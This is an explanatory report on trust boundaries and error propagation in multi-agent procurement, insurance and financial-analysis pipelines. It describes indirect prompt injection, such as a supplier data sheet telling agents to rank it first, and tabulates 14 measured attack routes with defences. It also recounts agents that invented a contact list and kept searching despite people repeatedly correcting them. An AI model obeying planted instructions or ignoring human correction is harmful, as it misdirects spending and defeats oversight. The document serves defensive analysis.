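# Multi-agent procurement and financial analysis pipelines: where trust boundaries fall and how errors spread between agents

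## What do these pipelines look like, and what passes between the agents?

A multi-agent pipeline is software in which several AI agents each do part of a task and pass their results to one another. Companies build them for office work that used to pass between employees, such as collecting supplier quotes and raising purchase orders, reading company filings and writing investment reports, checking insurance claims, and proposing trades. The final output is usually a commitment of money or a recommendation that leads to one. An agent late in the chain often can't see the original quote or filing and works from what earlier agents produced, so a wrong price introduced near the start can look like an ordinary result by the end.

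### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

An agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, running in a software loop that lets it plan a step, use a tool, observe the result and continue. *Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026), a design for supermarket supply chains, contrasts agents with ordinary chatbots, whose users write the prompt, read the answer and decide what to do next. An agent does all of this without a person at each step. Tools are the programs an agent can call, such as a search of an inventory database or a function that submits a purchase order. Flowr connects its agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to other software. The tools largely determine how much harm a mistake can do, because an agent that can submit orders, and not just write text, can buy the wrong goods.

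An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the parts to other agents (sub-agents) and combines their results. Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026), who work at the German business-software company SAP, describe one in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale*. They tested their design on up to 200 simulated agents for finance, procurement and other departments. A planning model reads short summaries of all the available agents, picks the relevant ones and draws up a graph of steps, some of which run in parallel while others wait for an earlier result. Before each call, a smaller model writes the sub-agent's prompt from the task and the results so far, so the sub-agent receives this prompt rather than the previous agent's original answer. When the sub-agent responds, a model determines whether to continue, ask again or change the plan.

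In a handoff, one agent passes a result or request to another, either as free text or as fixed fields. The agents in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026) use fixed fields. They read filings that US companies submit to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and pass along a structured record that grows at each stage. An ordinary program can do much more with fixed fields than with a paragraph. For example, it can compare a field marked "unit price" with a database, although the format doesn't guarantee that the number is correct.

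A system's topology is the pattern of which agents pass information to which others. Kulkarni and Kulkarni compare four topologies. The simplest is a chain. In the second, several agents read different parts of a filing in parallel, and a merging agent settles conflicts by a vote weighted by confidence. In the third, workers report each field to a supervisor with a confidence score, and the supervisor sends back any field scoring below 0.85, at most twice. The fourth adds a verifying agent, which checks formats, looks for support in the source text and runs tests such as whether total assets equal liabilities plus equity. After three failed corrections, it releases the best answer so far with a warning flag.

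One reason to divide the work among agents is the length of the documents. The annual reports in Kulkarni and Kulkarni's collection averaged 142 pages and about 187,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), more than the 128,000 that some of their models could take in at once. This reason is weakening, since one model they tested could already take in a million. Other reasons are more durable. Sub-agents can work at the same time, a cheap model can handle the easy fields, and a firm can replace one agent without rebuilding the rest. These reasons don't imply that several agents make fewer mistakes than one.

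### From a request to a payment

Procurement begins with a request, often a vague one. *IndustryLLM* (2026) describes a language model trained for industrial purchasing that turns a buyer's chat messages into a request for quotation, a form with fixed fields for the product and how it is to be made. The model extracts the attributes and prompts the buyer for any required fields that are missing. When the messages conflict on the length of a part, it records the length as unknown and checks with the buyer before searching any catalogue.

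Some firms add a check at this point. Pactum (2026), which sells negotiation software, announced an agent that compares each purchase request with contract terms, preferred suppliers and approved price lists before its negotiating agents contact anyone. The agent can correct discrepancies itself or flag them to a buyer. If the approved price list contains an error, the agent could copy it into the request as a correction.

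A search agent takes the finished request and returns candidate suppliers with their quotes. An extraction agent turns the quotes into a table of prices, quantities, shipping charges and delivery times. This step has traps even when every supplier is honest. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) uses an artificial purchase-order task that opens with eight quotes in random order. Four are the current approved offers. Two are superseded versions with higher prices and shorter delivery times, one is a draft with a lower price, and one belongs to a different purchase. An agent that picks the draft passes on a real number from a real document, at a price that nobody has approved. The next step computes each supplier's landed cost:

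landed cost = quantity × unit price + fixed shipping

What moves on is one number per supplier. The word "draft" has dropped out.

The compliance check assesses whether the firm should deal with a supplier at all. The United Nations University developed *Vanguard-MAS* to vet technology vendors. Its orchestrator splits the risk criteria into tasks, investigating agents search the web, and an auditing agent checks facts and confirms that the cited links open. A risk analyst agent then maps the findings onto the requirements, and a "devil's advocate" agent searches for lawsuits and known security flaws. The output is a report headed by a go, no-go or conditional verdict, and is much smaller than the input. Human review remains part of the process.

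A scoring agent combines cost, delivery time and the compliance verdict into a ranking, and the winner's name and price go into a purchase order. In Flowr, one agent drafts the order and a written justification for the choice of supplier, a second agent deals with the supplier, and a supply chain manager has to approve before anything goes out. Finally, software or an agent compares the supplier's invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then releases the money. Because the invoice is checked against an order that the earlier steps produced, an invoice with a wrong price will match if the order contains the same wrong price.

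### From a filing to a report or a trade

The research version of a financial pipeline copies the division of labour in an analysts' office. Singh and Pawar (2026) built a simple four-agent example in *The Hallucination Snowball*. The researcher extracts exact figures from SEC filings, and the analyst uses those figures to compute ratios and year-on-year changes. The writer turns the computations into a narrative of 300 to 500 words, which the reviewer checks for internal consistency. Only the researcher sees the filings. No handoff includes a record of where a number came from or how certain it is, so the reviewer can notice that two paragraphs disagree but can't tell whether both are wrong.

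*From Earnings Calls to Investment Reports*, by Satapathy, Liew and colleagues, describes a pipeline that puts writing before analysis. A writer agent drafts a report directly from the transcript of an earnings call, the conference call in which a company's managers discuss its results. An analyst agent checks the draft against financial data from an outside provider and returns criticism, which the writer uses to revise. An editor agent sends the draft back for more revision until it approves the draft or reaches the maximum number of rounds.

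Trading systems add a decision at the end. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) notes that multi-agent systems in finance tend to mirror investment firms, and the best example is *TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Four analyst agents cover company fundamentals, social-media sentiment, news and price patterns, and each writes a report into a shared record. Two researcher agents read the reports and debate for a set number of rounds, one arguing for the investment and one against. A facilitator agent picks the prevailing view and records it. The trader agent uses the reports and the recorded view to decide whether to buy or sell, and gives its reasons. Three risk agents of differing caution debate the trader's plan, and a fund-manager agent makes the last adjustments, approves the trade and executes it. The fund manager is the final decision agent because its output becomes the trade with no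 further check.

Xiao and colleagues chose written reports over long conversation because, they argue, details get lost or distorted as messages accumulate, as in the game of telephone. That seems right, but while written reports protect a figure from being garbled on the way, they don't ensure that the analyst wrote down the correct figure. An analyst's error would reach both debaters, since they argue from the same four reports.

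### From a claim to a payout

Insurers use a similar chain of claim triage, coverage check, fraud check and payout. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, a system of seven agents that the German insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle claims for food spoiled during power cuts. The company's example is a customer in Adelaide who loses 250 Australian dollars' worth of food in a 20-hour outage and files a claim online. A planner agent starts the work while a cyber agent monitors data security. The coverage agent reports whether her policy covers the loss, the weather agent confirms that a storm matches the claim, and the fraud agent reports any signs of fraud. A payout agent sets the amount, and an audit agent summarises these decisions for an employee. The agents take less than five minutes, after which the employee decides on the payment.

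So the employee sees a summary written by the last of seven agents. That may be enough when the purchase is food to fill a fridge.

### Three kinds of seed error

A seed error is the first wrong item in a chain. It can be an honest mistake, falsified data or a planted instruction, and a check that catches one of these can be useless against another.

Some errors are honest mistakes, such as a misread figure. Kulkarni and Kulkarni found executive pay the hardest part of a filing to extract, partly because the models had to distinguish "target" from "actual" compensation. If an agent reports a chief executive's target bonus as the bonus paid, checking the figure against the filing will expose the mistake, because the filing itself is correct. Singh and Pawar stress that errors of this kind need no attacker. Agents that follow their instructions faithfully will pass them on.

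Falsified data is false information that contains no instruction to the agent. If someone changes the price of a $620 pump to $400 on a supplier's price list, the extraction agent will copy $400 correctly. The extracted price will match the list, so only a second source, such as the contract or an earlier invoice, will reveal the error.

In indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material an agent reads, and the agent may obey it as if it came from its user. For example, a supplier's product data sheet might include a passage telling any agent that reads it to rank that supplier first. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. Checking prices will not help, because the attack targets the agent's task and every figure in the file may be accurate.

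### What is in use in 2026

Working systems exist in procurement and insurance, but most public accounts come from the companies that run or sell them. The most concrete procurement account is SAP's *AI Agents to Take Over 100,000 Manual Order Confirmations at Lemvigh‑Müller* (2026). Lemvigh‑Müller, a Danish wholesaler of steel and plumbing and electrical goods, sends out about 175,000 purchase orders a year, and around 60% of the suppliers' confirmations come back as unstructured documents. One agent sorts the incoming email, a second extracts prices, quantities and delivery dates from the PDF files, and a third compares them with the orders in SAP's software. If they match, the process continues automatically; otherwise a person takes over. The firm's IT director says that earlier automation failed and that this attempt worked because the task was split among separate agents. The 100,000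 in the title is probably the number of confirmations the agents could eventually handle each year, since they so far serve only selected supplier inboxes. The company says it is too early to measure the effect on error rates.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, report that Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, but their source is Pactum's own website. They add that such production systems usually operate with approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off.

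The record is better for insurance, though Allianz's accounts leave the extent of human approval unclear. Its first account of Nemo says that payout decisions are never automated. A later page, *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, says that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, but leaves open whether a person still confirms each approval. The same page reports that fully automated processing handled 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025. In the pet system, software reads the invoice, AI models compare it with the policy, and uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz does not describe this system as a team of agents, but it does show that a large insurer will let software settle small claims on its own. More ambitious agents for motor and health claims were still in development when Allianz announced its partnership with the AI developer Anthropic, according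 to City AM's *Allianz and Anthropic Forge Global Partnership to Advance Responsible AI in Insurance*. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* reports that a claims tool at the reinsurer Swiss Re produced more than 1,000 fraud alerts in its first year, though the number of correct alerts would be more useful.

Vendors claim much more than this in their announcements. PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) relays one software firm's description of its product, and Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) quotes another, CLARA Analytics, on its "end-to-end AI workforce" for injury claims. These product launches are not evidence that customers let the agents spend money unsupervised. Bain & Company's *The rise of autonomous, intelligent procurement* describes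 more modest progress, with procurement teams still running pilots and adding AI tools to old systems. Bain sells advice on this transition, so it has some interest in finding that companies are behind. Flowr is a proof of concept with one supermarket chain, and the SAP researchers say that their simulation does not establish readiness for production.

Financial pipelines are the hardest to observe. Beinsure's *Google Cloud launches Gemini Enterprise for insurance and financial services* (2026) reports a new set of finance agents and a planned deployment at Deutsche Bank. TradingAgents ran on historical data. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) screened the academic literature, kept 40 papers and counted 15 systems that turn market data into executable trades on their own. Trading firms' private systems may look quite different. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, observes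 that competition gives these firms good reason to keep strong results secret. It also cites a benchmarking study that found that published trading agents had been tested over short periods of rising prices, or on data that had leaked into the models' training.

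## Where do the trust boundaries fall?

A trust boundary is a point where information or a request passes between parties or components that warrant different levels of trust, so it should be checked there. The most obvious boundary is between a supplier and a buyer. Others are inside the buyer's own software, for example between an agent that reads supplier files and an agent that can issue orders.

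### Truth, authority and identity

Three separate questions come up at every boundary: whether the content is correct (truth), whether the sender is allowed to tell the receiver what to do (authority), and whether the sender is who it claims to be (identity).

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Suppose a pump supplier logs in to the buyer's portal with its own password and uploads a quote, along with a safety certificate that expired last year. The login establishes the supplier's identity, but it doesn't make the certificate valid or give the supplier any say in how the buyer ranks the quotes. A purchasing manager with the authority to order 30 pumps may still type the wrong part number. A data sheet with a planted instruction may still have correct figures, and an impostor can copy a genuine price list word for word.

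A source's reliability also depends on the subject. A supplier is the best source for its own asking price but a poor one for its safety record, so a single label such as "trusted supplier" is too coarse to be very useful.

### From the supplier's file to the payment system

In the procurement pipeline, a quote usually arrives through an email inbox or a portal, where ordinary software can check the sender's identity. The extraction agent then reads the file. It should record the price as the supplier's offer, treat any claim about certification as unconfirmed, and not follow any instructions the file contains. An agent that returns a flat table of fields cannot record these distinctions.

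The compliance agent is more exposed because it reads the open web and calls outside tools. One agent in Vanguard-MAS checks that cited links open, but this shows only that a page exists, not who wrote it or why. Attackers can also get in through the tools. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts warn that a tool can send arbitrary instructions back to the model, and that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

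The extraction and compliance agents pass their results to the scoring agent. All three belong to the buyer, so identity is easy to establish and it is tempting to skip the other two questions.

The orchestrator's instructions to sub-agents carry authority, while the sub-agents' results should come back as plain data. In the system that Dhanyamraju and colleagues simulated at SAP, however, a model writes each new prompt from the task and the results so far. In a design like that, a sentence from a supplier's file could pass through one agent's result into the next agent's prompt, where it would look like an instruction from the orchestrator.

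Drafting the purchase order turns information into a request to spend money, and authority to spend has an amount and a date attached. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A company authorises its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a multi-day negotiation, a manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The supplier has done nothing wrong, and the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

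Once the order leaves the company, the supplier's confirmation comes back across the same boundary. Fixed fields help less here than inside one firm. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to each side. The buyer might read a deadline as the day the pumps arrive, and the supplier as the day they leave the warehouse.

At the end of the pipeline, the payment system receives a request to pay. If the system is conventional software, it can check that the request carries a valid credential and that the invoice matches the order. A wrong payment can pass both checks, because the credential shows only who sent the request, the order may contain the same mistake as the invoice, and nothing at this stage tests whether the safety certificate was real.

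### How a supplier's claim becomes the buyer's finding

In the certificate example, Supplier B's file states that the pump meets a safety standard, and the compliance agent reports, "Supplier B: certified." The scoring agent receives this from another of the buyer's agents, with no sign that the only evidence is Supplier B's word. The boundary between the companies is at the inbox, but the decision to believe the supplier takes effect two steps later, at a handoff between two internal agents where nobody may have thought to add a check.

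This is transitive trust. The scoring agent trusts the compliance agent, which accepted the supplier's statement, so the scoring agent relies on the supplier although no one decided that it should. ASD's ACSC makes the same point about security, noting that if agent A fully trusts agent B, an attacker who compromises B can affect A too.

Agents can also come to trust false information through a shared file, without exchanging messages. Reid and colleagues recount a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look it up, created an empty file named after the list. Every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list. The agents came from different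 developers, so using different models didn't prevent the error. This is one anecdote from an experiment with few controls, but a purchasing system has many shared files that could spread errors in the same way, such as a supplier register that several agents can edit.

An obvious answer is to pass the original document along with the summary, and some firms already do something similar. In the tightly scoped systems that people in industry described to Reid and colleagues, the receiving agent gets the whole original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. They also found that in mid-2026 companies rarely connected agents across business functions by design, so long chains of internal trust may still be uncommon.

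But passing the original along exposes every agent that receives it to any hidden instruction in the supplier's file. Summarising can remove such an instruction, which is why Reid and colleagues list paraphrasing between agents among the defences. Summarising can also remove the words "the supplier states that", so it may protect the next agent from hidden instructions while making it easier to mislead about the facts. A designer who considers only one of these risks will probably make the other worse.

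### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a component that uses its own permissions on behalf of a requester who lacks them. The term is older than language models. This can happen without a malfunction or a stolen password, because the component has real authority and applies it to the wrong request.

Suppose a catalogue agent can look up products but can't spend money, and a purchasing agent can issue orders of up to $20,000. The catalogue agent reads a data sheet containing a planted instruction and asks the purchasing agent to order 30 pumps at $620 each. The $18,600 total is within the limit, both agents are who they claim to be, and the price may be correct. But nobody with the right to buy pumps requested them, and checking the purchasing agent's own permissions won't reveal that.

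ASD's ACSC describes a worse version, again hypothetical. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity, the audit logs look legitimate. They correctly record which agent acted but can't show on whose behalf.

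Any software can become a confused deputy, but language models are unusually prone to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Reid and colleagues add that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind a prompt. Models may also follow malicious commands more readily from other agents than from people. *The Three Attack Surfaces in Multi-Agent Communication* (2026), a tianpan.co blog post, describes a study of 17 models in which 82% carried out malicious commands from another agent after refusing the same commands from a user. The exact figure deserves caution because the post is a secondhand account of the study.

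The remedies, which a later section covers, involve narrowing an agent's permissions for each task and checking its authority again when it acts.

### Who can check what: three tiers of governance

A firm can answer all three questions only for the parts of a system it can see. In an August 2026 Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds any two agents in them.

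Under *singular governance*, one organisation governs every agent. It sets their goals and permissions, issues their identities and can log every handoff. Trust rests on provenance, or knowing where each agent came from. The organisation can therefore check identity and authority at every step, and can compare an agent's output with the document the agent read. But it doesn't control the information that enters the pipeline, and it can't tell from a supplier's file whether the supplier is lying.

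Firms can easily misjudge whether they are in this tier. A buyer may build its system assuming that a person at the supplier answers its emails. If the supplier starts using an agent to answer them, the buyer's system then includes an outside agent. The buyer may not know this, since no one can force the supplier to disclose it.

Under *federated governance*, several organisations run agents under agreed rules, which the participants negotiate or a platform sets. Each company can inspect its own agents. The platform can verify identities, enforce a common message format and watch for patterns across participants. But a buyer can't look inside a supplier's agent, and each company's logs stay separate unless the agreement provides for combining them. A supplier's signature on a shared delivery record shows that it committed to the statement but doesn't prove that the delivery happened, a limit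 that Reid and colleagues note of signed records in general. A buyer that discovers a mistake after the supplier has shipped the goods can't reverse the deal alone.

Their examples include Pactum's negotiations for Walmart, although the suppliers there are still human, so negotiation between two companies' agents is still a next step. They also put Allianz's Nemo in this tier. One insurer runs the system, but the claimant, or the claimant's own agent, takes part under terms that the insurer sets.

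In *open environments*, no common authority exists, and the buyer can check very little beyond its own agents. It may not know which company an agent belongs to, or even whether it is dealing with an agent. Past behaviour is weak evidence, because one party can register many identities and have them vouch for each other. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. Another assessment of the site found 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. Reid and colleagues advise assuming that any counterparty may be hostile, and either restricting the agent to a few harmless actions or dealing only through shared standards that others have chosen to adopt. Some of the infrastructure for such standards exists. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets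 the merchant and the banks recognise that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. This helps establish identity and authority at the point of payment, but not whether the product matches its description.

The tiers are a good guide to who could perform a check, but not to whether anyone does. A company with full control of its agents can still leave every internal handoff unchecked.

### A test of 14 attack routes

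*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) was an early demonstration that a planted instruction can copy itself from one agent to the next. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), Paul and Nandy tried to measure how often planted instructions succeed at different boundaries. They built a six-agent pipeline to analyse SEC filings. An orchestrator directs a retrieval agent that fetches filings, a code agent that runs calculations, an analysis agent that interprets the material, a compliance agent that checks it against regulations, and an output agent that delivers the result. Each agent's standing instructions tell it to refuse unauthorised requests.

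The attacker can influence what at least one agent reads but controls none of the agents. For each of 14 routes, the researchers prepared 50 attack texts and reworked those that failed in early rounds. They ran the texts on three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and reported the highest of the three success rates. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope, so a false revenue figure that led to a bad report would not count.

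| Where the attack enters | Route | What the attacker tries to do | Target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Instruction override | Replace the standing instructions | Orchestrator | 22% |
| User input | Role impersonation | Pass off user text as a system message | Orchestrator | 18% |
| User input | Task hijacking | Change the goal midway | Orchestrator | 16% |
| Tool outputs | Document poisoning | Plant instructions in a document | Retrieval agent | 48% |
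| Tool outputs | API response injection | Plant them in another program's reply | Code agent | 44% |
| Tool outputs | Schema drift | Slip in data fields that carry instructions | Analysis agent | 38% |
| Tool outputs | Tool metadata poisoning | Plant them in a tool's description | Orchestrator, code agent | 42% |
| Agent messages | Response poisoning | Pass instructions on in an agent's answer | Any agent | 36% |
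| Agent messages | Context window pollution | Crowd out the receiver's own instructions | Orchestrator | 28% |
| Agent messages | Format mimicry | Make an agent's answer look like a system message | Any agent | 34% |
| Agent messages | Delegation chain manipulation | Have work sent to agents outside the planned path | Orchestrator | 26% |
| Coordination | Routing manipulation | Send a task to an unsuitable agent | Orchestrator | 32% |
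| Coordination | Result aggregation poisoning | Corrupt the combined result | Orchestrator | 28% |
| Coordination | Termination suppression | Keep a compromised task running | Orchestrator | 24% |

Attacks through tool outputs succeeded most often, at 43% on average, compared with 31% for messages between agents, 28% for attacks on coordination and 19% for user input. Most of what a procurement or research agent reads is material it has fetched through tools.

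Response poisoning by definition starts from an agent that is already compromised, and Paul and Nandy don't say whether the 36% rate includes the step of compromising it. If it doesn't, and the two steps are independent, a poisoned document would get past both the retrieval agent and the next one about 0.48 × 0.36 = 17% of the time. That is much lower than either rate alone, but still far too high for a system that can move money.

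They also report that four of the six agents were vulnerable to at least one attack. The table names exactly four agents as targets and includes the compliance and output agents only under "any agent". It therefore lists no separate rate for the compliance agent, even though the paper opens with a scenario in which that agent passes on a tainted approval.

The researchers then added four defences, first separately and later together. Message signing attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of earlier contributors to each message. Sanitisation checks format and length at every agent's boundary and uses a small classifier to detect instructions. Role-based access limits each agent to the tools it needs for its job. Anomaly detection compares the traffic between agents with a map of the expected flows.

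| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Agent messages | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Role-based tool access | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

The drop is large in every column, but some details are puzzling. Paul and Nandy attribute the fall from 31% to 2.8% to the fact that injected text can't forge a signature. That should stop an impostor, but a genuine agent that has absorbed a bad instruction would sign its poisoned answer with its own valid key. The record of earlier contributors may explain the fall, but they didn't test it separately. Sanitisation also left the success rate for messages between agents unchanged, which is strange because it inspects every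 one of them.

The paper's headline result is also inconsistent with its stated method. It reports an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2%, but weighting the combined rates by the number of routes, as the paper says it does, gives 3.2% rather than 4.2%. The defences look effective either way, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figure.

The defences added 225 milliseconds to a run of 4.8 seconds, which hardly matters in purchasing. False alarms might matter, because somebody has to deal with each one. The sanitiser's classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to each message independently, a run with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm.

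These rates may not apply to other systems. With 50 attempts per route, a rate of 48% has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way, so the ranking of individual routes is uncertain. The gap between tool outputs and user input is wide enough to take seriously, at least for this pipeline. Reporting the worst of three models raises the rates, and newer models may resist better. However, the attack texts were fixed, and a real attacker would adapt to the defences, so real attacks could succeed more often. Paul and Nandy cite a review in which adaptive attackers succeeded more than 85% of the time against leading defences. They presented their study at AIWILD, a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), and workshop papers usually face lighter review than main conference papers.

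Other evidence suggests that pipeline design matters a great deal. Wang and Zhang tracked a planted marker through 950 runs with five leading models, recording whether it reached an agent, stayed in the system, passed to another agent and led to an action. The marker reached every model, but what happened after that differed. A single success rate from one six-agent system doesn't show those differences, so a firm would have to test its own pipeline.

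### The same risk in a bank

The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS), an industry body that develops shared software and standards for financial firms, includes *Multi-Agent Trust Boundary Violations* in its catalogue of AI risks. The entry lists five ways problems can pass between agents: corrupted messages, contaminated shared databases, impersonation of a more powerful agent, permissions inherited from another agent, and failures that spread to dependent components.

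This covers more than the 14 routes because it includes false content as well as planted instructions. In one scenario, a compromised document agent gives manipulated information to an agent that decides on loans. In another, a compromised fraud-detection agent clears a fraudulent transaction and the payment agent lets it through. Each FINOS scenario starts from a compromised agent, which is narrower than necessary, because an uncompromised fraud-detection agent that accepted a forged document as genuine would issue the same false clearance.

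The entry contains no measured rates. Paul and Nandy's test couldn't produce a rate for the fraud scenario either, because a payment agent that pays on a false clearance stays within its permitted scope.

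## What happens to one wrong figure as agents rework it?

A common way to estimate the reliability of a pipeline is to multiply the reliabilities of its steps:

P(all steps right) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of five steps is independently right 95% of the time, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. This calculation shows how small error rates compound over a long chain, but it is much less useful for predicting what happens to a figure that is already wrong.

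### What the multiplication assumes

The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. Neither assumption holds in real systems, so the true figure can be higher or lower. *GraphFlow* (2026) reports that clinical software succeeded in 97.08% of its attempts to create an order in a health-record system. If failures were independent, five such calls would all succeed about 86% of the time. But one outage can break several calls at once, and retries or staff recover some failed calls.

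If failures are not independent, the bounds in *Odds Law* (2026) imply that five steps that are each 95% reliable produce a correct result between 75% and 95% of the time. The rate is 95% if the failures always hit the same runs and 75% if no two failures ever hit the same run. Both figures still assume that nobody repairs any errors.

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) adds repairs. Suppose a check flags a share *c* of wrong steps and fixes a share *r* of those it flags. It also flags a share *f* of correct steps and spoils a share *b* of those. The reliability of each step becomes

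p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

The false alarms matter a lot because most steps were right to begin with. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors and fixes 80% of those, but also questions 10% of correct steps and spoils half of the ones it questions. Each step's accuracy then falls from 95% to about 93.5%, and the five-step chain's accuracy falls from 77% to 71%. If the check questions only 1% of correct steps, the chain's accuracy rises to 89%.

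*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of requests to other programs, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a record. For chains of 20 subtasks, multiplying the success rates of the separate subtasks predicted 41.4% success, but the models achieved 74.4%. Both figures exclude two groups of tasks in which no model could finish many of the chains. Part of the gap arises because the grading covers only the last subtask and those earlier steps that the rest depends on. The other likely reason is that a model that handles the early part of a task tends to handle the later part too, so failures cluster in a few runs.

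The error rate can also rise within a run. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third.

A more basic problem is that the formula counts only new mistakes, so it misses a wrong figure passed from one agent to the next. Suppose the first agent misreads a cost and the second correctly computes a growth rate from it. The second agent's step counts as a success, and so does the writer's when it reports that rate accurately. Making these later agents more reliable at following their instructions with the inputs they receive does not remove the wrong cost.

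Other agents' failures show a similar pattern. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A Claude model annotated the runs. The sample leaves out errors that agents repaired, which the next section covers, so these rates don't measure how often errors get through.

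### Following 346 altered figures

Singh and Pawar measured what happened to wrong figures in the chain of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer described earlier. They took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of questions and reference answers about company filings. For each question, a program altered two or three figures in the researcher's output before the analyst received it. It altered 346 figures in total: 270 dollar amounts, 49 percentages and 27 other large numbers. It moved dollar amounts and large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

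GPT-4o then looked for the errors in each agent's output. It had no access to the correct values, so it had to judge by plausibility. It detected 72.0% of the altered figures in the researcher's output and 50.9% in the reviewer's.

Singh and Pawar attribute the fall in detection to the figure being transformed. A raw figure becomes a computed ratio, then a phrase in a narrative, then part of an approved report, and at each step a reader has less to check. That is surely part of the cause, but some of the fall is probably due to figures dropping out of the text, because a writer with a limit of 500 words leaves things out and a judge can't detect a figure that is no longer there. In a later run without any checks, 92.2% of the altered figures were still in the text after the analyst and only 65.9% after the writer.

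A wrong figure can still do harm after it drops out of the text, though. The researchers counted a figure as present if the altered number appeared, within a tolerance of 2%. That count would probably miss a false growth rate calculated from the altered number if the writer had left out the number itself.

They also tracked each altered figure individually, using more than one detection method. At least one method found 244 of the 346 figures (70.5%) at all four stages. Another 37 were detectable only in the researcher's output, and 31 were detectable up to the analyst's output but not after it. At the final stage, no method detected 23.7% of the altered figures.

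Singh and Pawar's breakdown contains seven figures that no method detected in the researcher's output but that some method detected later. Their conclusion that every error was detectable at the start therefore doesn't follow from the fact that no figure went undetected at all four stages. Reworking a figure occasionally exposes an error. For example, a wrong cost can look ordinary until someone computes a growth rate from it and the rate looks absurd.

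Four other models judged the researcher's output, where the figures were still in their original form:

| Model | Dollar amounts | Other large numbers | Percentages | All 346 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 49.3% | 37.0% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6% | 55.6% | 98.0% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.1% | 85.2% | 95.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 85.6% | 81.5% | 98.0% | 87.0% |

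Wrong percentages were the easiest to catch because a shift of several points often looks odd by itself. Wrong dollar amounts were harder, since a large company's costs could easily be a fifth higher than they are. The better models still caught most of them, possibly helped by having seen the public filings, which may have been in their training data. They would have no such help with a private supplier's quote. Singh and Pawar project from the measured decline that even Qwen3.5 would detect only 60–65% of errors after the last agent, but they didn't test this.

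The chain's design also matters here. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three agents, but each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In Singh and Pawar's chain, only the researcher sees the filing.

### From Boeing's costs to an approved report

The paper's running example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, roughly what the company spends to make the things it sells. The altered figure is $71.2 billion, which is 12.8% too high, so the true cost is about $63.1 billion.

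In the researcher's output, the wrong figure is just a claim about one line of one filing, so anyone with the filing open can disprove it in a minute.

The analyst then uses the wrong figure to compute a change from the year before. Suppose the earlier cost was $60 billion. The true figure would give growth of about 5%, and the altered one gives almost 19%. The calculation is correct, but the 19% doesn't appear in the filing, so a checker has to find both inputs and redo the calculation.

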